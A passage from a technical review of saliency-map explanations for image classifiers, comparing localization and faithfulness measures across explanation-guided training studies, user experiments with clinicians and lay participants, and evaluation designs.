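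Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found this problem in a small network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. To make the network ignore each point's height, they penalized the network's gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes became vertical near every training point but still curved between them, so height still mattered. The boundary straightened only when they also smoothed the whole network strongly, which can reduce accuracy. They also proved a related result for Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves.

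Their remedy is to alter the irrelevant region during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. They tested it on handwritten digits placed next to a coloured decoy that revealed the label in training but was wrong in the test. Accuracy was 15 percent with ordinary training, 73 percent with the gradient penalty, 68 percent with one version of the alterations, and 97 percent with both.

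The results on skin lesions were less favourable. Half of the non-cancerous images in that dataset contain a coloured patch, so a network can use the patch to classify an image as non-cancerous. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 56 to 67 percent, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80 to 63 percent. The combined method reached about 70 percent on both, so it depended less on the patch than the ordinary network did but missed more cancers.

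### Better-placed maps of brain tumours

Explanation-guided training doesn't always need annotations. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, start from the idea that moving or flipping an image should move or flip its map in the same way. Their method, contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC), takes an image's Grad-CAM map, transforms it, and compares it with the map of the transformed image. The two should be similar to each other and different from the maps of other images in the batch, which discourages the network from producing the same central blob every time. The loss for one image is

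CGC loss = −log [exp(s_own / τ) / sum over all images j of exp(s_j / τ)]

Here s_own is the similarity between the image's two maps, and s_j is the similarity between its transformed map and the map of transformed image j, where j ranges over all the images, including this one. The parameter τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With two images and τ = 0.5, similarities of 0.9 to the image's own map and 0.5 to the other image's map give a loss of 0.37. If the similarity to the other image's map falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18.

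On ImageNet photographs, CGC raised the share of a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map inside the object's bounding box from 54.8 to 71.8 percent. Insertion AUC rose from 0.486 to 0.522, but classification accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.6 percent. Pillai and colleagues explicitly assume that Grad-CAM is truthful.

Akter and colleagues tested whether CGC's better localization comes with better faithfulness on the Cheng brain tumour dataset, where the tissue around a tumour can reveal its type. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC, divided the 233 patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test images. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups.

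| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing Game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion AUC | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localization scores improved by considerably more than the standard deviation between groups. Among the faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localization should not count as a gain in faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion AUC are smaller than the standard deviations between groups, so the results don't establish that faithfulness fell either.

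Deletion curves from two networks are also hard to compare, because they reflect each network's confidence and tolerance of masking as well as the quality of its maps. If one network's output is 0.05 higher than another's at every stage of masking, its insertion and deletion AUCs will both be 0.05 higher, even if its maps are equally accurate. The table shows this pattern, with insertion AUC minus deletion AUC equal to 0.37 for both networks. CGC may have made the network more confident on partly masked scans without making its maps more or less faithful. Testing each network on scans with pixels removed in random order would help to separate these effects.

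The results for individual tumour types are also mixed. For meningioma, CGC lowered insertion AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised IROF from 0.44 to 0.53. For glioma, it raised insertion AUC from 0.81 to 0.92 but lowered IROF from 0.42 to 0.39. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed, which fixes the random parts of training, such as image order. The five groups therefore show how results vary between patients, but not how much they would change if the same network were retrained.

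A standard ResNet-50's last-layer Grad-CAM map closely follows the network's final step, so CGC must have changed which cells of that layer the class score comes from. The network could still be relying on the same pixels as before, because a cell over the tumour can also carry information about the surrounding anatomy.

### Earlier evidence from chest X-rays and questions about images

Measuring accuracy after a shortcut changes avoids some of these problems. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues created such a test for pneumonia in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). Chest X-rays can be taken from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In the training images, 90 percent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test images most came from the other.

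They compared ordinary training with five ways of using boxes that radiologists had drawn around pneumonia. GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues both penalize gradients outside the boxes. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the boxes. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the full image and for the shuffled version. Adversarial training makes the two sets of features hard for a second network to tell apart.

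| Training method | Classification AUC after the shift | IoU of gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the ordinary network's 0.20 shows that it relied heavily on the view. ActDiff corrected this best, although its maps agreed slightly less with the boxes than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best-placed maps but recognised pneumonia no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. That score is still higher than 0.20, which suggests that it relied less on the view than the ordinary network did.

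Localization and accuracy did improve together in a second X-ray task, recognising an enlarged heart when the model could use the hospital as a shortcut. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 and the IoU from 0.40 to 0.62, and GradMask raised them to 0.74 and 0.57. The target was a circle that left out the edges of the image, rather than an outline of the heart. Viviano and colleagues conclude that better maps are an unreliable sign of better generalization on real images. They did not test whether the maps were faithful, so a low IoU may result from a map that misrepresents what the model uses. They also suggest that filters learned from tissue inside the boxes may respond to similar patterns elsewhere in the image.

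Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, included faithfulness in a study of networks that answer questions about images. These networks receive a description of each detected object instead of the pixels, so the results may not carry over directly to ordinary image classifiers. The VisFIS method adds four objectives to the task loss:

| Objective | What the added loss penalizes |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Wrong answers when only the important regions are visible |
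| Uncertainty | Confident answers when the important regions are missing |
| Invariance | Map score outside the important regions |
| Alignment | Differences between the map and the annotation |

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives use the annotations to change the images, while the invariance and alignment objectives use them to change the maps. On CLEVR-XAI questions with a shifted answer distribution, using all four objectives raised accuracy from 36.8 to 43.8 percent. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3 percent, so the improvement depended on marking the right objects and not just on the extra loss. Although using all four objectives with the real annotations improved accuracy, it lowered the rank correlation between the maps and the annotations from 0.29 to 0.23. Alignment alone raised that correlation to 0.37, but accuracy reached only 41.6 percent.

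Ying and colleagues then examined 4 million individual predictions. Among the most faithful maps, the network's answer was correct about 12.5 percent of the time when the map agreed least with the annotation, and about 90 percent of the time when it agreed most. Among the least faithful maps, accuracy was almost the same whatever the level of agreement. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a well-placed map suggests a correct answer only if the map describes the network correctly.

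### Clothes, backgrounds and three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four VisFIS objectives separately on image classifiers with known shortcuts. The classifiers had to name items of clothing in small Fashion-MNIST pictures placed on photographic backgrounds, and the outline of the item served as the annotation. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images but in only 10 percent of the main test images, which is chance for ten classes.

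On a ResNet18, the two objectives that act on the map raised importance mass (relevance mass accuracy computed with absolute values) by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under the shortcut shift by no more than 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency, which trains the network on images that show only the item of clothing, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. For each setting, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, so even these gains may be slightly overstated.

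The sufficiency objective helped most with the corner square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, because showing only the item removes them completely. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothes. None of the objectives made much difference when the shortcut was weak or absent.

To measure reliance without a saliency map, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks the item and the shortcut separately:

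foreground preference = accuracy with only the item visible − accuracy with only the shortcut visible

Suppose a network is right 40 percent of the time when it sees only the item and 90 percent when it sees only the shortcut, giving a foreground preference of −50 points. If training changes these figures to 60 and 70 percent, the preference rises to −10 points. The network now uses the item better, but it is still more accurate when it sees only the shortcut. The two accuracies are worth reporting separately because the preference also rises when a network gets worse at using the shortcut but no better at recognising clothes.

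Sufficiency produced the most reliable shifts toward the item, mainly with corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment produced smaller and less consistent shifts. The measure probably favours sufficiency somewhat, because only that objective trains the network on the kind of image used in the test, which shows the item on a plain average background. Sufficiency also did better on complete images with a randomized shortcut, which is better evidence that it changes what the network uses.

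Dembinsky and colleagues also compared six explanation methods. The invariance and alignment objectives used plain gradient maps during training. Importance mass improved most for those maps and for the related SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It improved less consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the image and should also have shown the change if the network had fully switched from the shortcut to the clothes. The difference suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the kind of map targeted in training.

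### When the map moves further than the model

The faithfulness results were less expected. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, lowest-scoring first and highest-scoring first, and measured how long the network kept its original prediction, giving more weight to the early steps. The faithfulness score was the difference between the two results. On the ResNet18, sufficiency often lowered this score in the settings where it improved the network's behaviour most. When backgrounds matched the label 95 percent of the time, sufficiency raised both accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

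The clearest example is a network trained with all four objectives on images whose corner square matched the label 95 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose under the shortcut shift, it relied more on the clothes and less on the square, and its maps moved onto the clothes. But the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the map further toward the clothes than it moved the model. The network still relied partly on the square, but its maps no longer showed this, whereas before training they had correctly shown its reliance on the square. In general, a model's maps can be altered with little change in its behaviour.

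This could happen in the five-region example. Suppose the scanner marker supplies 80 percent of the model's output at first, and the map shows this correctly. Training then reduces the marker's share to 50 percent, but the map shows only 10 percent.

| | Lesion's share of the output | Lesion's share of the map | Insertion AUC − deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
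| After training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After training, if the map were correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model has improved, since it uses the lesion more, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.68 to 0.30. Even a correct map would have scored only 0.50, because the model now spreads its evidence more evenly. The further drop to 0.30 occurs because the map shows a larger improvement than the model made.

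The same may be true of the clothes experiment. A network that relies on a small square can change its prediction when that square is removed, while one that recognises a whole coat may keep its prediction after losing a sleeve. Training on clothes against an average background may also make the network less sensitive to the average colour that the main test uses to replace pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues got similar overall results when they added noise to the pixels instead, so the choice of replacement probably isn't the whole explanation. Their account is plausible, but the fall in faithfulness doesn't show how much of the change came from the map rather than the model.

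### Guidance that does change the model

Guiding the maps can also change a network's behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained networks on photographs that showed landbirds only against land and waterbirds only against water, then tested them on photographs that mixed birds and backgrounds. An unguided network recognised 43.4 percent of waterbirds on land. Guidance with boxes on a random 1 percent of the training images raised this to 56.1 percent. When the task was to name the background instead, guidance towards the region outside the box raised accuracy on the hardest group from 56.6 to 62.8 percent.

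The improvement in both directions is good evidence that the guidance affected what the network used. But 56.1 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes, so the background probably still influenced many predictions. These figures also come from B-cos networks, whose maps directly show each pixel's contribution to the output. Changing such a map requires changing the contributions, so guidance may be more effective here than with post-hoc maps of an ordinary network.

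The choice of target may matter as much as the type of map. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. An unguided network tended to follow the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. They therefore calculated the stress around the tip with a standard formula from fracture mechanics and used the regions of high stress as the target for Grad-CAM++ maps. The binary version of the target was 1 wherever the stress exceeded a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the gradual version decreased as the stress did.

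For comparison, the researchers trained other networks with misleading targets in the corners of the image. They trained ten networks for each target and measured faithfulness with a deletion score before and after the guided phase. Lower validation losses and deletion scores are better. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region as the crack tip, measured here on the experiment least like the training data.

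| Target | Validation loss | Deletion score before | Deletion score after | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, binary | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Stress, gradual | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Both stress targets improved predictions and the deletion score, while both misleading targets made the deletion score worse. This is the best evidence here that guidance can improve localization and faithfulness together, because the results for the misleading targets show that steering the map is not enough by itself. The unguided networks are a weaker comparison because their deletion scores before and after have the same average, standard deviation and confidence interval, which suggests that the table repeats a single measurement. The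 deletion scores also come from different networks, so part of the change may reflect differences in how well the networks tolerate masking.

The benefit did not extend to every test. On the least familiar experiment, the binary stress target had the highest reliability, but the gradual one had the lowest, with large differences between its ten networks. Reliability also doesn't measure whether the marked region is in the right place. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that constraining maps can help when the target reflects what causes the label. Stress around a crack tip meets that condition better than most expert masks, because the formula connects the tip's position to the network's input measurements. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks have a meaningful target without manual annotation.

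## Studies with human users

People use saliency maps to judge whether a prediction is right, to predict what a model will do, to notice shortcuts and to make better diagnoses. Localization and faithfulness scores are much cheaper than experiments with people, so it would be useful if either kind of score predicted how well a map supports these tasks. Two early experiments, both from 2021, tested this, one with localization scores and the other with a faithfulness score. A 2025 study compared both kinds of score on the same maps.

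### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network.

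On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accepting every label above a fixed confidence gave the right decision 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8 percent. All three kinds of heatmap helped, including the one that did not depend on the network. That map cannot be faithful, so its benefit must have another source, such as drawing attention to the object. When the task was to check dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule.

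Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy on each image with three localization scores for the image's explanation map: the Pointing Game, IoU and a pass-or-fail score based on IoU. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so localization accounted for at most 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. For the other combinations of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. This analysis covered only images that the network had classified correctly, where the right decision is always to accept the label. It therefore cannot show whether well-placed maps also lead people to accept wrong labels.

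### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by asking 1,150 online participants to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, and most groups also saw maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps, because a map might give the answer away. The measure for each round was

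utility = accuracy of people trained with maps / accuracy of people trained without maps

The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After one round, people trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6 percent of the network's answers, compared with 55.7 percent for people trained without maps, which gives a utility of 1.39. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape, and the third used two kinds of fox that a ResNet-50 often confuses. The table gives utility over all three rounds.

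| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements for huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves, but no method helped with foxes.

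Good localization would have been a disadvantage in the husky task, because a correct map of that network highlights the snow.

Faithfulness, as measured by deletion scores, did not predict utility either. Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relation between the two, though its direction is uncertain with only six methods per task. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the most faithful. Deletion rankings also depend on the replacement value, so the result is stronger evidence that deletion scores do not predict usefulness than that faithfulness does not.

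They suggest that the maps failed on foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the model tells two species apart by their ears, a viewer of even a perfectly faithful map still has to work out whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. In line with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

### Ratings, abilities and scores for the same maps

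Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in a study with 166 participants who had degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 was right on that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end they rated their trust and satisfaction.

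| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Relevance mass accuracy (bounding boxes) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Insertion AUC | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
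| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The three kinds of measure led to different conclusions. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods. Grad-CAM was the most helpful method. Its users estimated the network's accuracy best and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but not significantly fewer than Guided Backpropagation users. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of seven mathematical scores, including deletion and localization, and Grad-CAM had the lowest localization score.

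Grad-CAM users had a small advantage, and guessing would have given about 50 percent wrong predictions. The study had no group without maps, so it does not show that any of the maps helped. Differences in presentation may also have contributed to the advantage. Grad-CAM maps were overlaid on the clearly visible photograph and LIME maps on a faint copy, while Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, although everyone saw the original photograph above the map.

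Within a single method, better scores sometimes went with more accurate estimates. When relevance mass accuracy was 0.1 higher, estimates were 1.4 points closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer for Guided Backpropagation. When deletion AUC was 0.1 lower, they were 4.3 points closer for Guided Backpropagation and 2.4 points closer for LIME. But higher insertion scores for LIME went with worse estimates.

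These associations are based on only 12 classes, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If people tend to guess 75 percent, they will guess accurately for any class where the network is 75 percent accurate, whatever the maps look like. The maps may also be better placed for classes on which the network does well.

Kares and colleagues describe many of the associations as counterintuitive, but some may seem so only because of how they interpret the sparseness score. They treat low sparseness as a sign of a concise map, whereas the usual sparseness score is higher for more concentrated maps. Their entropy score supports the usual interpretation, since it ranks Guided Backpropagation as the most concise method and Grad-CAM as the least, which matches the order from highest to lowest sparseness. Reversing their interpretation of sparseness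 makes two of the unexpected results expected, and Guided Backpropagation then leads on five scores instead of four.

Guided Backpropagation has been tentatively suggested for audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. That advice is risky because, in weight-randomization tests, the method's maps hardly depended on the layers that distinguish between classes.

### What specialists think of the maps

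Medical studies often ask specialists whether a map looks right. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists who co-wrote the paper assessed maps for 100 melanomas that a network had classified correctly. They graded asymmetry and border irregularity from 0 to 2 in both the lesion and the map, then compared the grades. For colour, they judged directly how well the map's warm areas matched the lesion's abnormal colours.

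| Method | Full agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement | Preference rank (two dermatologists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40% | 54% | 6% | 1 and 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 37% | 51% | 12% | 2 and 1 |
| LIME | 36% | 54% | 10% | 5 and 4 |
| Eigen-CAM | 32% | 54% | 14% | 4 and 5 |
| Score-CAM | 30% | 54% | 15% | 3 and 3 |

Grad-CAM's combined agreement of 94 percent is only 16 points above chance, because two grades picked at random on a three-point scale would match or differ by one step 78 percent of the time. Some agreement was also accidental. LIME divides an image into irregular patches, so its maps almost always look asymmetric, as melanomas usually do. Eigen-CAM tended to put a rectangle over the whole lesion, which covered the abnormal colours without picking them out.

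The maps' position is also less informative because another network first cut out the lesion and removed most of the background, so the classifier had little besides the lesion to use. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues themselves caution that a map that highlights the lesion does not prove that the network has learned anything clinically meaningful.

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) asked a radiologist with more than ten years of experience to score LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy chest X-rays. The scale ran from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant), and most maps for both groups scored 0. The maps often highlighted clear areas of lung or regions outside the lungs.

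One radiologist's scores for 60 images are limited evidence, and they come from a study meant to promote an alternative, a model that predicts clinical findings before the diagnosis. Scores for the healthy X-rays are also hard to interpret, because a healthy scan has no lesion to highlight. Even for the images showing cancer, the radiologist may have given some zeros to maps that correctly showed the network using irrelevant parts of the image.

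In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained of broad, generic and misplaced highlights in the explanation maps. The maps' relevance mass accuracy, a localization score, was between 0.05 and 0.41. Five of the radiologists said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Specialists' opinions may therefore track localization fairly well, but like localization scores, they do not test whether the maps are faithful to the model.

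*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used a questionnaire in which 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Such questionnaires can record whether users feel they understand the decision, but checking whether they do requires a test, such as asking them to predict the model's answers.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs and disregard the rest. A radiologist who suspects a tumour and sees it highlighted in the explanation has little reason to look further, even if the network responded to a scanner mark instead.

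In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants one prediction at a time with its explanation, hid the class names, and asked whether the prediction seemed correct. With Grad-CAM maps, participants accepted 72.4 percent of the correct bird identifications and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, they accepted 70.8 percent of correct and 55.2 percent of wrong predictions.

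In a harder test, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 71.2 percent of the time on birds that the network had identified correctly, but only 26.4 percent of the time on birds it had misidentified, which is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues interpret the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without an explanation, so some participants may have been inclined to say yes regardless. They also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and three localization scores for the Grad-CAM maps. This is only weak evidence against the idea that well-placed maps reassure people, because participants did not know the predicted class and so, unlike a radiologist who reads "tumour" beside a map, could not check whether the map highlighted the right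 thing.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice a model's shortcut when the explanation map shows it. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards one diagnosis in patients over 80, and that their maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

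Healthcare Dive reports that an unbiased model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Even a map that shows the model using a shortcut may therefore fail to protect readers from the model's errors, perhaps because they do not recognise the highlighted region as a warning.

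Neither experiment directly tests the radiologist's situation. A direct test would require a model known to use a shortcut. Some clinicians would see maps that faithfully show what the model uses, and others would see maps moved onto the lesion. If the second group accepted more of the model's mistakes, the difference would measure the harm done by maps that mark the lesion but misrepresent the model.

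### Whether maps improve diagnosis

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them saliency maps. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, and the others found mixed results or no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 percent of deliberately wrong classifications, although the explanations in that study included decision rules as well as SHAP.

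The figure for improved diagnosis probably overstates what the explanations contributed. In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction and 88.5 percent with SmoothGrad maps as well. Most of the gain came with the prediction, and the further 0.8 points with the maps were not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

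In the only study to test a model during live patient care, 45 emergency physicians received the model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as one of the few with a low risk of bias. They rate about 60 percent of the studies as high risk, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

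## Evaluation designs that take account of both properties

In the user studies, neither localization nor faithfulness scores reliably predicted how much a map would help people. Most evaluators still have only these scores, so they must decide whether agreement with an expert mask should count in a map's favour. Some researchers think it should not, some think it mainly tests the model, and others keep it as a separate requirement.

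### The case for leaving localization out

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that an annotator's box does not depend on the model. If a faithful map misses the box, they attribute the mismatch to the model. They regard finding such mismatches as the purpose of an explanation, so penalising a map for showing one would defeat that purpose.

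Wang and Wang illustrate this with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, the model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, so each product is exactly that pixel's contribution to the score. They changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent, but the Pointing Game result fell from 100 percent to 0.

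The Pointing Game gave zero to an exact map of the score, but the example is less decisive than it looks because that map was a poor guide to why the model chose one digit over another. Suppose the scores for "7" and "1" are 5 and 3, and the corner pixel adds 10 to both. The pixel contributes more than any other to the score for "7", but it doesn't affect the choice of "7" over "1". It doesn't change the class probabilities either, so a deletion test based on probabilities would also find it unimportant.

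Wang and Wang also tested a VGG-16 with random, untrained weights. They altered ImageNet photographs imperceptibly until the network classified 99.96 percent of them correctly, compared with 0.10 percent of the originals. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects precisely for a trained VGG-16 but not for the untrained one. A localization score would penalize Grad-CAM for missing the objects, although there is no particular reason to expect an untrained network to rely on them.

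Rewarding agreement with human annotations also raises an ethical objection. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss text models in which a selector picks words and a classifier labels the text from those words alone. They imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. If "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, the selector may infer a negative label from that word. But if it has learned to imitate human annotations, it may pass on only "disappointed", which sounds more acceptable and hides the objectionable association. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue", because users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. By analogy, rewarding an image explanation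 for highlighting tumours could hide a network's reliance on a scanner mark.

These are good reasons not to reward a method for localization, but they don't make localization uninformative. A doctor with a faithful map still needs to know whether it falls on the lesion. Wang and Wang advise only that evaluators should not rely on plausibility alone and keep it separate from faithfulness. In the VisFIS study of question answering, agreement with the annotation was a good sign that an answer was correct, but only when the map was faithful.

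Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is not enough, because a technically faithful explanation can still be misunderstood. They trained a classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words in news articles. It predicted the text models' decisions 35 to 42 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. The pattern of highlighting therefore carried information about the decision that a reader would not think to look for.

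### Localization as a test of the model

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that comparing maps with human masks primarily evaluates the model. They trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and then fine-tuned it in two ways. One version learned to move its Grad-CAM maps towards radiologists' masks and the other to move them away. The hit rate in the table is the Pointing Game result. (The cardiomediastinum is the heart and the other structures between the lungs.)

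| Fine-tuning | Classification AUC, atelectasis | Hit rate, atelectasis | Classification AUC, enlarged cardiomediastinum | Hit rate, enlarged cardiomediastinum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Towards the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same explanation method, so a hit rate of 0.11 cannot be attributed to Grad-CAM alone. It is less clear what changed in the networks, because the fine-tuning acted directly on the maps, and the training experiments showed that a map can move further than the evidence the network relies on. Baniecki and colleagues accordingly describe their subject as the combination of a model and an explanation method.

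Their later experiments suggest that the method matters too. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-201 towards and away from the masks separately for each of four methods, and measured the difference in relevance mass accuracy. For networks first trained on other radiology images, the difference was 0.060 for SmoothGrad, 0.033 for the plain gradient, 0.018 for Integrated Gradients and −0.002 for LRP. When several methods explain one unchanged network, the network alone cannot cause the differences between their scores. In the lymph-node study, Grad-CAM++ had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM on every network, although the network does determine which of the two should have the higher score.

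### Explanation alignment

If localization gives information about the model, it can be reported as a property of the model. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan's *Explanation Alignment* averages the agreement between saliency maps and human annotations over a dataset and reports it alongside accuracy. It measures agreement with the Pointing Game and the IoU score from Shared Interest, an earlier method for comparing saliency maps with human annotations.

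In one test, a coloured square was added to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. One network trained on squares whose colour matched the digit, and another on squares of random colours. Both were at least 98 percent accurate when the colours matched. For the network trained on random colours, the gradient map peaked on the digit in 69.9 percent of images. For the network trained on matching colours, it peaked on the digit in only 4.8 percent and on the square in 93.7 percent. When the colours were made random, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours fell from 99.6 to 46.1 percent, which confirms that it had relied on the square.

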